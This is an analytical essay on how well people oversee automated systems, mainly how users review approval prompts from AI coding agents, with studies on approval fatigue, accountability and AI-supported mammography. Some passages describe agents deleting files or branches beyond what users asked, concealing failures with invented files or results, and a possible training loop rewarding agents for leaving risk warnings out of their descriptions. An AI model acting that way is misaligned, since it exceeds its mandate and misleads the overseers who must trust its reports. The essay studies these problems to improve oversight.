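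Artificial-looking threats inflate the catch rate less than simple bags do. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search the same pictures. Threats at an odd angle to their surroundings were easier to find, but they raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out the simplest bags lowered it by about ten points. Airports could therefore make the test more realistic by projecting more threats into cluttered bags. An employer can also use the catch rate to track change rather than to estimate how many real errors get through. The planted errors must still be hard enough to find, because a tired reviewer may keep catching obvious errors long after she starts missing subtle ones.

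Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted faults. The airport in Buser's study used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. A screener with an average workload would have seen about 2,760 projections over all four years, so she must have seen many images more than once. Hit rates rose over this period, and the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity. Comparing hit rates for new and old images would help to separate the two. Replacing faults regularly limits the problem, but an employer with few realistic ones may run out.

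Familiarity with the system can be dangerous too. A screener who flags a bag and learns that it contained no projection may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe, even though any threat in it would have to be real. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly because such tests teach screeners to expect real objects.

Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. If one item in 1,000 contains a real error, planting ten more makes errors 11 times as common, and people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. Reviewers also have a new reason to check, since missing a planted error may count against them, whereas missing a real one may harm only the customer. An employer who plants errors for one month a year will therefore measure a higher detection rate than reviewers achieve in the other eleven. If planting is permanent, the measured rate reflects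 normal working conditions, and any extra care is a benefit.

But extra care is not always an improvement. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the employer also needs to know how often she rejects sound items. The projection system in Buser's study could not provide this figure, because screeners also stop bags for harmless reasons, such as a bottle that is too large. Where reviewers handle separate documents or decisions, a second person could estimate it by examining a random sample of the rejected items.

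Staff may resent being deceived. None of these studies measured resentment, but the TSA changed its annual skills exam after screeners complained that parts of it caused needless anxiety and harmed their performance. An employer can reduce the deception by announcing the programme in advance, keeping only the timing secret, and revealing each planted error straight away. Using the results to improve training or workloads rather than to punish individuals should also help. Ten planted errors a month are too few to rank reviewers fairly, and people who fear punishment have reason to warn each other when they spot a test.

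## How carefully do people review the actions of AI agents?

An AI agent works in a loop. It plans a step, takes an action such as editing a file or running a command, reads the result and plans the next step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain that the software around the agent can add checkpoints to this loop. At a checkpoint, an *approval prompt* shows the next action, and the agent waits until a person allows or refuses it.

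One task can produce dozens of prompts because each action may need its own approval. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the fix takes six rounds, each with three edits and one test. If every edit and test needs approval, she will answer 24 prompts. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Some users of such agents would face hundreds of prompts in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

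Many prompts are also hard to judge, because they show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little; some cases involved both. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they don't show how often prompts prevent it.

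*Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. It may have the same causes as alert fatigue in hospitals: habituation, disbelief and overload. But unlike alerts, which signal a problem, approval prompts appear whether or not anything is wrong. Most of the actions are harmless, so approving them is usually correct as well as quick. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether a user is reading the prompts.

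### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people would approve a dangerous command placed among ordinary ones. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

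Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The 95% interval runs from about 12% to 16%, so chance cannot explain such a low figure. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check that it was about to make the default for many users, and the check blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
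|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it allowed. They would have refused about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. People therefore helped least where the check failed, perhaps because the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognize as dangerous.

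Testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report randomly assigning session length or the position of the dangerous command, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

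Anthropic's testers could have refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later on without any of them becoming less careful, if the more careful testers stopped sooner. Suppose half the testers read slowly and would refuse 29% of dangerous commands at any point, while the other half click quickly and would refuse 5%. Together they would refuse 17% of early commands, but if only the fast half got past 50 prompts, the late figure would be 5%. These figures match Anthropic's result exactly. Real testers may well have tired too, like Vance's students, who rejected fewer risky apps after three weeks of warnings. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign each tester to meet the dangerous command early or late, and count those who stopped before reaching it.

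### How much does the 13.6% tell us?

Anthropic published the result in an announcement defending a change to its product, and it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The announcement gives no examples of the commands, so readers cannot judge how obvious the danger was. An independent vendor recorded the decisions, which reduces the risk of counting errors, but Anthropic chose the comparison and could have chosen one that favoured its case.

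The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a temporary environment. A programmer who approves a deletion in her own project may lose a week's work. Some testers may have thought the environment was meant to be broken. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than people working alone.

The most serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 13.6% of those, the same share as for dangerous commands, they could not tell the two apart at all. If they refused 3%, the share of prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary work, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8. If they refused only 0.5%, it was about 1.5, which would mean they could distinguish the commands moderately well but demanded very strong evidence before refusing. More training in recognising dangerous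 commands would help people with low sensitivity more than people who recognise a possible danger and approve anyway.

The missing figure also makes the comparison with the automated check incomplete, since a check could block 89% of dangerous commands by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. That result came from different commands and an earlier version of the check, but it makes it unlikely that the check reached 89% by blocking nearly everything.

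Even with these doubts, the low refusal rate matters, because programmers working on their own projects would have to refuse almost four times as often as the testers did to catch even half of such commands. The study is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous actions at a high rate when prompts are routine and little is at stake, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so in real projects.

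Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If more sessions with the automated check were flagged for trivial problems, their percentage would be lower even if serious harm was equally common overall.

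### People can do better with fewer and clearer prompts

People reviewed actions much better in an independent experiment with easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

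The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. They therefore refused about 6% of the required actions, a type of error rate that Anthropic's study lacks. Together, the blocking and refusal rates give a sensitivity of roughly 1.8, close to that of the reviewer in the earlier examples who caught 84% of faults with a neutral cut-off.

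The task was easier than supervising a coding agent. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. There were only 18 prompts, and people had not requested 39% of the actions, so they had reasons to refuse throughout the session. Rare targets are harder to catch, and Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones.

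The studies also define a bad action differently. One of the seven in Yan's study was an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people approved it. They may have thought the call was a good idea even though they hadn't asked for it, whereas few people would welcome a command that destroys their files. The group blocked about 68% of the other unrequested actions.

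People in Yan's other two groups saw fewer prompts but did not seem to review them more carefully. In one group, an AI model allowed eight actions and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. People approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that had to answer all 18 prompts. In the other group, people first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw 10.9 prompts on average and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

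Fatigue from the number of prompts cannot explain this pattern, because the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of them. People who had set their own rules may have felt protected by them and looked less closely at each request, though Yan did not test this. The groups are also not evenly matched, because a "never" rule removed some actions before anyone could refuse them, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later without random assignment. The sessions were too short to show much about what happens after hundreds of prompts.

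### What programmers say they do

Programmers report both careful reading and routine approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about approval prompts. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

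Respondents also said they adjusted their attention to the risk. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. For this strategy to be efficient, they would need to recognise risky requests at a glance. But a quarter focused on the command or title and about a third on the file name, neither of which necessarily shows what a script will do.

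The survey's percentages are self-reported and come from a sample recruited partly through the researchers' contacts and social media, so they may not hold for programmers in general. They are still hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result. If nearly half the testers had read carefully and caught every dangerous command they saw, nearly half of those commands would have been refused. Either the testers were much less careful than the survey respondents say they are, or people often miss dangerous commands even when they think they are reading carefully.

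One interviewee described checking every request as exhausting. Another said having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Some relied instead on a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do. Approving quickly in a sandbox may be sensible, because a missed error does less harm there. The same habit becomes dangerous if it carries over to a live system, though several interviewees said they were more careful outside sandboxes.

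### Why do people reject plans but not commands?

In Claude Code's usage records, users approved 93% of permission prompts according to the March account and 97% according to the August one. Anthropic takes the August figure as a sign that many people are clicking reflexively, but a high approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and the rest were acceptable, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

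The fall in rejections from 7% to 3% between the two accounts does not show that users became less careful. The agent may have improved, and Anthropic does not show that it calculated both figures for comparable groups of users.

The approval rate also leaves out every action for which no prompt appeared, just as a response rate for hospital alarms leaves out alarms that were disabled. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped all permission prompts. A company could therefore record careful answers to the few remaining prompts while most of the agent's actions get no review beforehand.

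When an agent presents a whole plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that people most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy, and that approving a plan lets them do so.

Reviewing plans might work better than reviewing single commands. A programmer knows what she asked for, so she can see when a plan would change the wrong part of the program. It is much harder for her to judge from a single command in the middle of the work whether the agent is going in the right direction. She can also reject a plan before the agent has done the work, when changing direction takes less effort.

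But the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that users read them more closely. Plans may need changing more often, since a safe plan can still differ from what the user wants. Users can also reject more commands than plans in total while rejecting a far smaller share of them. For example, a session with one plan and 60 permission prompts would contain, on average, 0.4 rejected plans and 1.8 rejected commands.

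A plan can also look sound but lead to a harmful command. In an example from Anthropic's own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. A plan that repeated her words would have given her no reason to object. Reviewing plans helps catch misunderstandings of the goal, but someone or something still has to check the few steps that could do serious damage.

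Mitchell and colleagues also find that experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. The agent may not follow the plan, even after a person approves it. We can't tell from Claude Code's rejection rates whether people catch more errors when they review plans or individual commands. To find out, researchers would need to plant comparable errors in both and measure the catch rate for each.

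### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users may approve fewer individual actions because they supervise by interrupting the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

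Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is reasonable, and it is a reason not to measure oversight by approvals alone. If a log showed a programmer approving half as many actions as before, her employer might conclude that she had stopped supervising the agent, even though she was watching its progress and correcting it.

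The increase in interruptions may have other causes, however. A user who approves each step can stop an unwanted action by refusing permission. Once she switches to automatic approval, she has to interrupt the agent instead. Her interruptions could therefore rise even if she objected to the same number of actions or fewer. Counting refusals and interruptions together would help show whether users object more often as they gain experience, but Anthropic does not report how that total changes.

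Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. People who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who start, and they may have been more eager to automate and more willing to interrupt from the beginning.

Most interruptions are not clearly about errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself classified these reasons, so the figures are approximate. They show that users were paying some attention, but not how many harmful actions users noticed or missed.

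Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff may have intervened less because less went wrong. But Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and a completed task can contain a mistake that nobody has found.

Supervising by interruption also works only if the person is watching and has time to act. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than the half-hour limit Mackworth recommended for continuous watching. A person who switches to other work during such a turn will probably see the result but not the action that caused it.

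Interrupting an agent can be a good way to correct reversible actions, but checking an irreversible action afterward is too late to undo it. In the same study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took for outside customers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a client.

The February study therefore weakens the case that fewer approvals mean weaker oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight is sound. Anthropic uses it to argue against requiring people to approve every action, which the company says creates friction without necessarily improving safety. The tester study supports that argument, since people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. But neither study measured how many harmful actions experienced users catch by interrupting.

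### Reviewing the finished code

Programmers can also do most of their checking after the agent has finished. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.9% of respondents said they manually reviewed the agent's changes, while a much smaller share said they read permission requests carefully. This approach suits software because programmers can run the code, compare it with the previous version and often undo the change.

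Reviewers may give AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. When programmers want to change shared code, they usually submit a *pull request*, which colleagues can examine before accepting it. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which pull requests written partly by AI were accepted faster and had fewer recorded comments and reviews than those written by people alone. Reviewers may have been less careful, but it's also possible that the changes were simpler or that the programmers had already corrected them while working with the AI.

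In an eye-tracking experiment by Salerno and colleagues, developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written and changed how they reviewed it, but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Their behaviour also differed from what they said they intended to do. Reviewers who look longer may not find more faults, just as the extra checks in *Looks Fine to Me* often missed the agent's silent defects.

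Automation may also leave less time for each review. Anthropic reports that business customers who used its automated check submitted about 25% more pull requests than those who didn't. If their colleagues spent the same total time on reviews, each pull request would get 20% less time. These customers chose to use the check, so it may not have caused the increase. But a company that removes approval prompts to speed up its agents should expect more work to arrive at the next stage of review.

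### Could careless approvals train worse agents?

Approvals could also affect how agents behave in future. Developers commonly train language models by rewarding the outputs people prefer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, careless reviewers will reward the wrong things. The training could then favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve. Such outputs would make later reviewers less careful, and their approvals would reinforce the same behaviour in agents.

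Suppose an agent can describe the same risky change in two ways. Reviewers approve the change 90% of the time when the description mentions that it might delete customer records, and 97% of the time when the description leaves this out. Training that rewards approval will favour the second description, although the change is no safer. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the reward depends on whether reviewers approve the change, not on whether they understand it.

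Careless approval does not always create this pressure, though. A reviewer who approves everything rewards both descriptions equally, so her approvals do not favour either one in training. The danger is greatest with half-attentive reviewers, who notice an explicit warning but not its absence. Other training signals can also favour an agent that reports the problem, such as when developers test whether the code works or penalise misleading summaries.

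Mitchell and colleagues cite research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with and flatter users. People often prefer and trust sycophantic models, so training on approval could plausibly reward outputs for being agreeable. They also cite work in which agents concealed failures, for example by inventing files or unsupported results. These findings support individual parts of the argument, but the authors call the full loop "potential" and report no experiment that demonstrates it.

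Evidence is missing for each link in the loop. Researchers would need to show that developers use approvals of agents' actions in training, that tired reviewers' approvals change what the agent produces, and that other reviewers catch fewer errors in the changed outputs. An experiment could train two copies of the same agent, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from people who had already answered hundreds of prompts. New reviewers would then look for the same planted errors in work from both copies. If they caught fewer in the second copy's work, that would directly support the argument.

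A simpler version of this problem can occur without retraining the model. Salerno and colleagues describe proposed systems that learn from a user's past decisions when to ask her again or what she would allow, but they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If she approves 50 file deletions without reading them, such a system could infer that she doesn't mind deletions and carry out the next one without asking her.

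## What restores scrutiny?

As with ignored alerts, the right remedy for careless review depends on the cause. Fewer prompts won't make a programmer doubt an agent she trusts too much, and a warning that she will have to answer for mistakes won't give her more time to find them. Earlier sections described two remedies. Practice failures during training led students to check diagnoses more fully, and warnings that change their appearance slowed habituation.

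### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

A reviewer may check too little because she faces no consequences for missing errors. Her employer can change this by making her *accountable*, so that she expects to explain her decisions to someone. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required people in a flight simulation to justify their strategies and results. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors and improved overall performance, but does not give the size of these effects.

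Accountability also seems to have offset the effect of a less reliable aid. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The accountable students may have checked the aid more, but error counts don't measure checking.

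Professional pilots responded differently. When Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of computerised aircraft for automation bias, varying how accountable the pilots were made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots may already feel answerable for every flight, so being held accountable by a researcher may add little. If so, accountability should help most in jobs where nobody currently asks about missed errors.

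The evidence is also thin. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. A researcher was present as an authority figure in those experiments, and nobody knew how long the effect of accountability lasted. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the others believed nobody was collecting data. The groups' scores differed significantly, but Wilkins did not consider the result conclusive. People who think nobody is collecting data may try less hard than usual, so part of the difference could come from the comparison group.

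Wilkins also cites a review of accountability between people, which found that it helped most when people knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves and did not know their audience. But most employees know their audience well, so a reviewer whose manager cares mainly about speed may prepare a good defence of quick approvals.

Accountability can also cause needless work. In the earlier example with one error in 1,000 items, even a reviewer who bore the whole loss had no good reason to do a two-minute check. A reviewer who fears blame for every miss may do the check anyway, or reject anything doubtful. Employers should count needless rejections as well as missed errors, and give reviewers enough time for the checks they expect.

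### Returning the task to the operator

Operators can also regain the habit of checking by doing the automated job themselves for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), using a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. People tracked a target and managed fuel while software monitored the engines. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, the software handed engine monitoring over only to people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. In the control groups, the software monitored the engines throughout.

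All participants detected few of the software's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then spent ten minutes in manual control detected significantly more afterward. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the gain would last until the next shift.

Manual control took up ten minutes of 90, or 11% of the time. Handing the task back only to people who need it would reduce that time, but an employer would first have to know who is missing failures. The researchers knew because they had staged the failures, and an employer would have to plant errors in a real control room to find out.

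Shorter spells of manual control did not have the same lasting benefit in a later experiment. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) gave students five-minute spells of manual control during four 25-minute sessions. The students detected more faults and responded faster while they had control, but apparently did no better once the automation returned. Five minutes may be too short to have a lasting effect. The study also had only 54 students, nine in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed a moderate gain.

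Returning the task is therefore promising but unproven over a working day. It also makes sense only where people can do the job safely, which rules out switching off an aircraft's collision warning to keep the pilots alert. A waterworks, however, could let its operator set the chlorine dose by hand for ten minutes, with an automatic limit to stop a dangerous mistake. This would help preserve the manual skills that Bainbridge expected to decay.

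### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who defers to a machine's recommendation may look at the evidence only after she has an answer in mind. Designers can interrupt this with a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes her think before she accepts the recommendation. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", a pause to reconsider a diagnosis. The most common version for AI advice requires the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the advice.

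*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it. People who gave their own answer before seeing a wrong suggestion performed better and followed it less than people who saw the suggestion first, but neither group avoided automation bias entirely.

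Agudo and colleagues tested whether people judge guilt more accurately when they decide before seeing an AI's assessment. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three criminal cases and received assessments from what they believed was an AI system. The first two assessments agreed with the testimony, and the third was wrong because it contradicted the testimony. One group saw each assessment before judging the defendant, and the other group judged first. Over the two experiments, wrong assessments made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when people saw them before judging. The participants were members of the public, and each faced one wrong assessment in the first experiment, so the result is only a rough guide to how officials would behave over hundreds of cases.

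Official systems often work in the opposite order. In Catalonia, officials use a program called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. They see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite this as a possible sign of excessive compliance. But the 18% figure doesn't cover prisoners in the lower classes, who may be the majority, and an 18% chance of reoffending may still be high compared with other prisoners'.

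Judging first could also make people ignore good advice, because they may defend the answer they have already given. In an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and learned that it was right 68% of the time. They changed their answers in a minority of cases, though some reluctance was reasonable given that accuracy. More encouragingly, Green and Chen found that people who estimated a defendant's risk both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw it first and those who never saw one.

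Forced deliberation doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three designs meant to force deliberation failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs were particularly ineffective among people who scored low on *need for cognition*, the inclination to engage in effortful thinking. Reviewers who have to wait or type an answer may still not consider the evidence.

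According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduced overreliance most were often those that users found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A reviewer who resents the extra step can enter a token judgement and move on.

The larger drawback of having reviewers decide before they see the machine's recommendation is the time it takes. Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes to decide a case herself and one minute to confirm a recommendation. Confirming 100 recommendations takes 100 minutes, but deciding every case first takes at least 400, which removes most of the reason for having the machine. If she decides first in only ten cases, the total is about 130 minutes. Those ten should be the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, since she will probably keep deferring to the machine in the other 90.

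It may be better to make the advice easier to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. It also describes a design that helped users verify and correct a data analysis by splitting it into goals and assumptions they could edit. If a check is worth 29 seconds of a reviewer's time, a design that cuts it from two minutes to 20 seconds gives her a good reason to do it without being forced.

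### Fewer requests, more time for each

Overloaded reviewers need fewer items, or at least a list that puts the most important first. Hospital studies provide more evidence about how staff respond to alerts than about harm to patients. Few studies of drug interaction warnings looked at clinical outcomes, and the dismissal rate can fall after a hospital removes alerts even if staff catch no more problems than before.

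A hospital that removes alerts should count medication errors and injuries before and after the change, including any that the removed alerts would have warned about. Ranking alerts is less risky than removing them because staff can still find the low-ranked ones, though few may read that far.

If a reviewer's time is fixed, asking her to review more can reduce the total number of errors she catches, even though it can seem safer. Every added request leaves her less time for the others.

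Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of which are harmful, and a reviewer has 200 minutes to examine them. Software ranks the actions by risk and sends her only the top-ranked ones. The top 100 include 14 of the harmful actions. Assume she catches 80% of the harmful actions she sees if she has at least two minutes for each action she reviews, and that her catch rate falls in proportion if she has less.

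| Requests sent | Harmful actions among them | Time per request | Catch rate | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 4 minutes | 80% | 7.2 |
| 100 | 14 | 2 minutes | 80% | 11.2 |
| 200 | 17 | 1 minute | 40% | 6.8 |
| 400 | 19 | 30 seconds | 20% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 12 seconds | 8% | 1.6 |

Increasing the reviewer's load from 50 requests to 100 helps because she had more time than she needed at 50. At 200, she sees three more harmful actions than at 100 but is half as likely to catch each one, so she catches about four fewer in total. If she reviewed everything, she would catch fewer than two.

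The result depends on how quickly her catch rate falls. If she could still catch more than about 66% of harmful actions in one minute, 200 requests would be better than 100. The result also depends on how good the ranking is. If the software chose actions at random, 100 requests would contain only two harmful ones, and she would catch 1.6 of them, the same number as if she reviewed all 1,000. Extra requests therefore do the most damage when the ranking is good, because they take time away from the actions most likely to be harmful. An employer can avoid the loss by adding reviewers as the number of requests grows.

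*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found a similar rise and fall in safety as an AI agent's actions went to review more often, but it simulated the reviewers and assumed they would tire. Real people may not follow this pattern. In Yan's experiment, the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of unrequested actions, though even that group answered only 18 prompts. However, the example may understate the benefit of sending fewer requests, because 14% of the top 100 actions are harmful, compared with 2% of all actions, and people detect a larger share of targets when targets are common.

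Even in the best row of the table, almost nine harmful actions go uncaught, six of which the reviewer never sees. Limiting requests makes the best use of her attention, but the remaining actions still need other protection, such as a sandbox or an automated check that blocks dangerous commands.

### Breaks and rotation

The obvious remedy for fading attention during a long watch is to let someone else take over. In laboratory experiments, a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline in detection. The operator's attention will presumably fade again after she returns, so a break may give her little more than another half-hour of good monitoring. If so, regular rotation would be more useful than one long break in the middle of a shift.

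Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents and training them to recognise the signs of fatigue. These proposals are not backed by a trial showing how many more errors people would catch.

Rotation requires staff and handovers. If two operators alternate every half-hour through an eight-hour night, they hand over 15 times. At two minutes each, the handovers take half an hour, and the second operator needs useful work between her turns. Frequent handovers may also make slow changes, such as a falling chlorine level, harder to notice, since neither operator watches all night. The operators could reduce this risk by reading out the current level and the level from the start of the shift at each handover.

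Rest will not help an operator who has stopped checking because she trusts the system, since she will trust it just as much after the break. It is also unlikely to help where attention isn't fading. The English breast-screening readers showed no measurable fall in detection while reading the mammograms of as many as 200 women, so they would probably have found few extra cancers with more breaks within a session.

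### Leaving routine checks to the machine

If people add little to a routine check, an employer could stop asking them to do it. The best test of this comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it.

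*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers followed the women for two years and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has failed to find them.

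| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the software reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and that screening found 29% more cancers. If workload means the number of readings, a 44% reduction implies that about 88% of examinations had one reader instead of two.

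The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline is stronger than the evidence. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial's main purpose was to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, which the researchers had defined as a rate no more than 20% higher. The upper end of the confidence interval, 18%, was just within that limit. An 18% higher rate would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,000 women.

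The evidence that screening detected a larger share of cancers is stronger, but this doesn't mean every extra detection prevented a later diagnosis. The published percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. If the roughly 80 extra cancers would all have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 80. They fell by 11, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval allows a fall of only about 33. So many of the extra cancers were probably slower-growing. Finding them early may still help, but some might never have harmed the woman.

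The trial gives good reason to remove many of the second readings. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so it didn't test removing radiologists altogether. It also can't show whether the risk scores or the marks on the images raised detection, since the AI group had both.

This transfer of work is easier to defend than most, for several reasons. The researchers compared software and radiologists working together with the existing arrangement, and randomly assigned women to one or the other. They measured missed cancers as well as time saved, and kept two readers for the scans that seemed riskiest. The case for Anthropic's automated check of agent commands is weaker because users chose whether to work with it.

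The remaining radiologist's job matters more than before, because on most scans no colleague will catch what she misses. Wrong AI ratings misled even experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, and a lone reader may come to rely more on the software's marks after years of seeing them. Women entered the trial over 20 months, which may be too short to reveal such a change. Gommers suggests, in comments quoted by AJMC, that radiologists could use the time they save for other clinical tasks, but they should spend some of it checking that the software still works.

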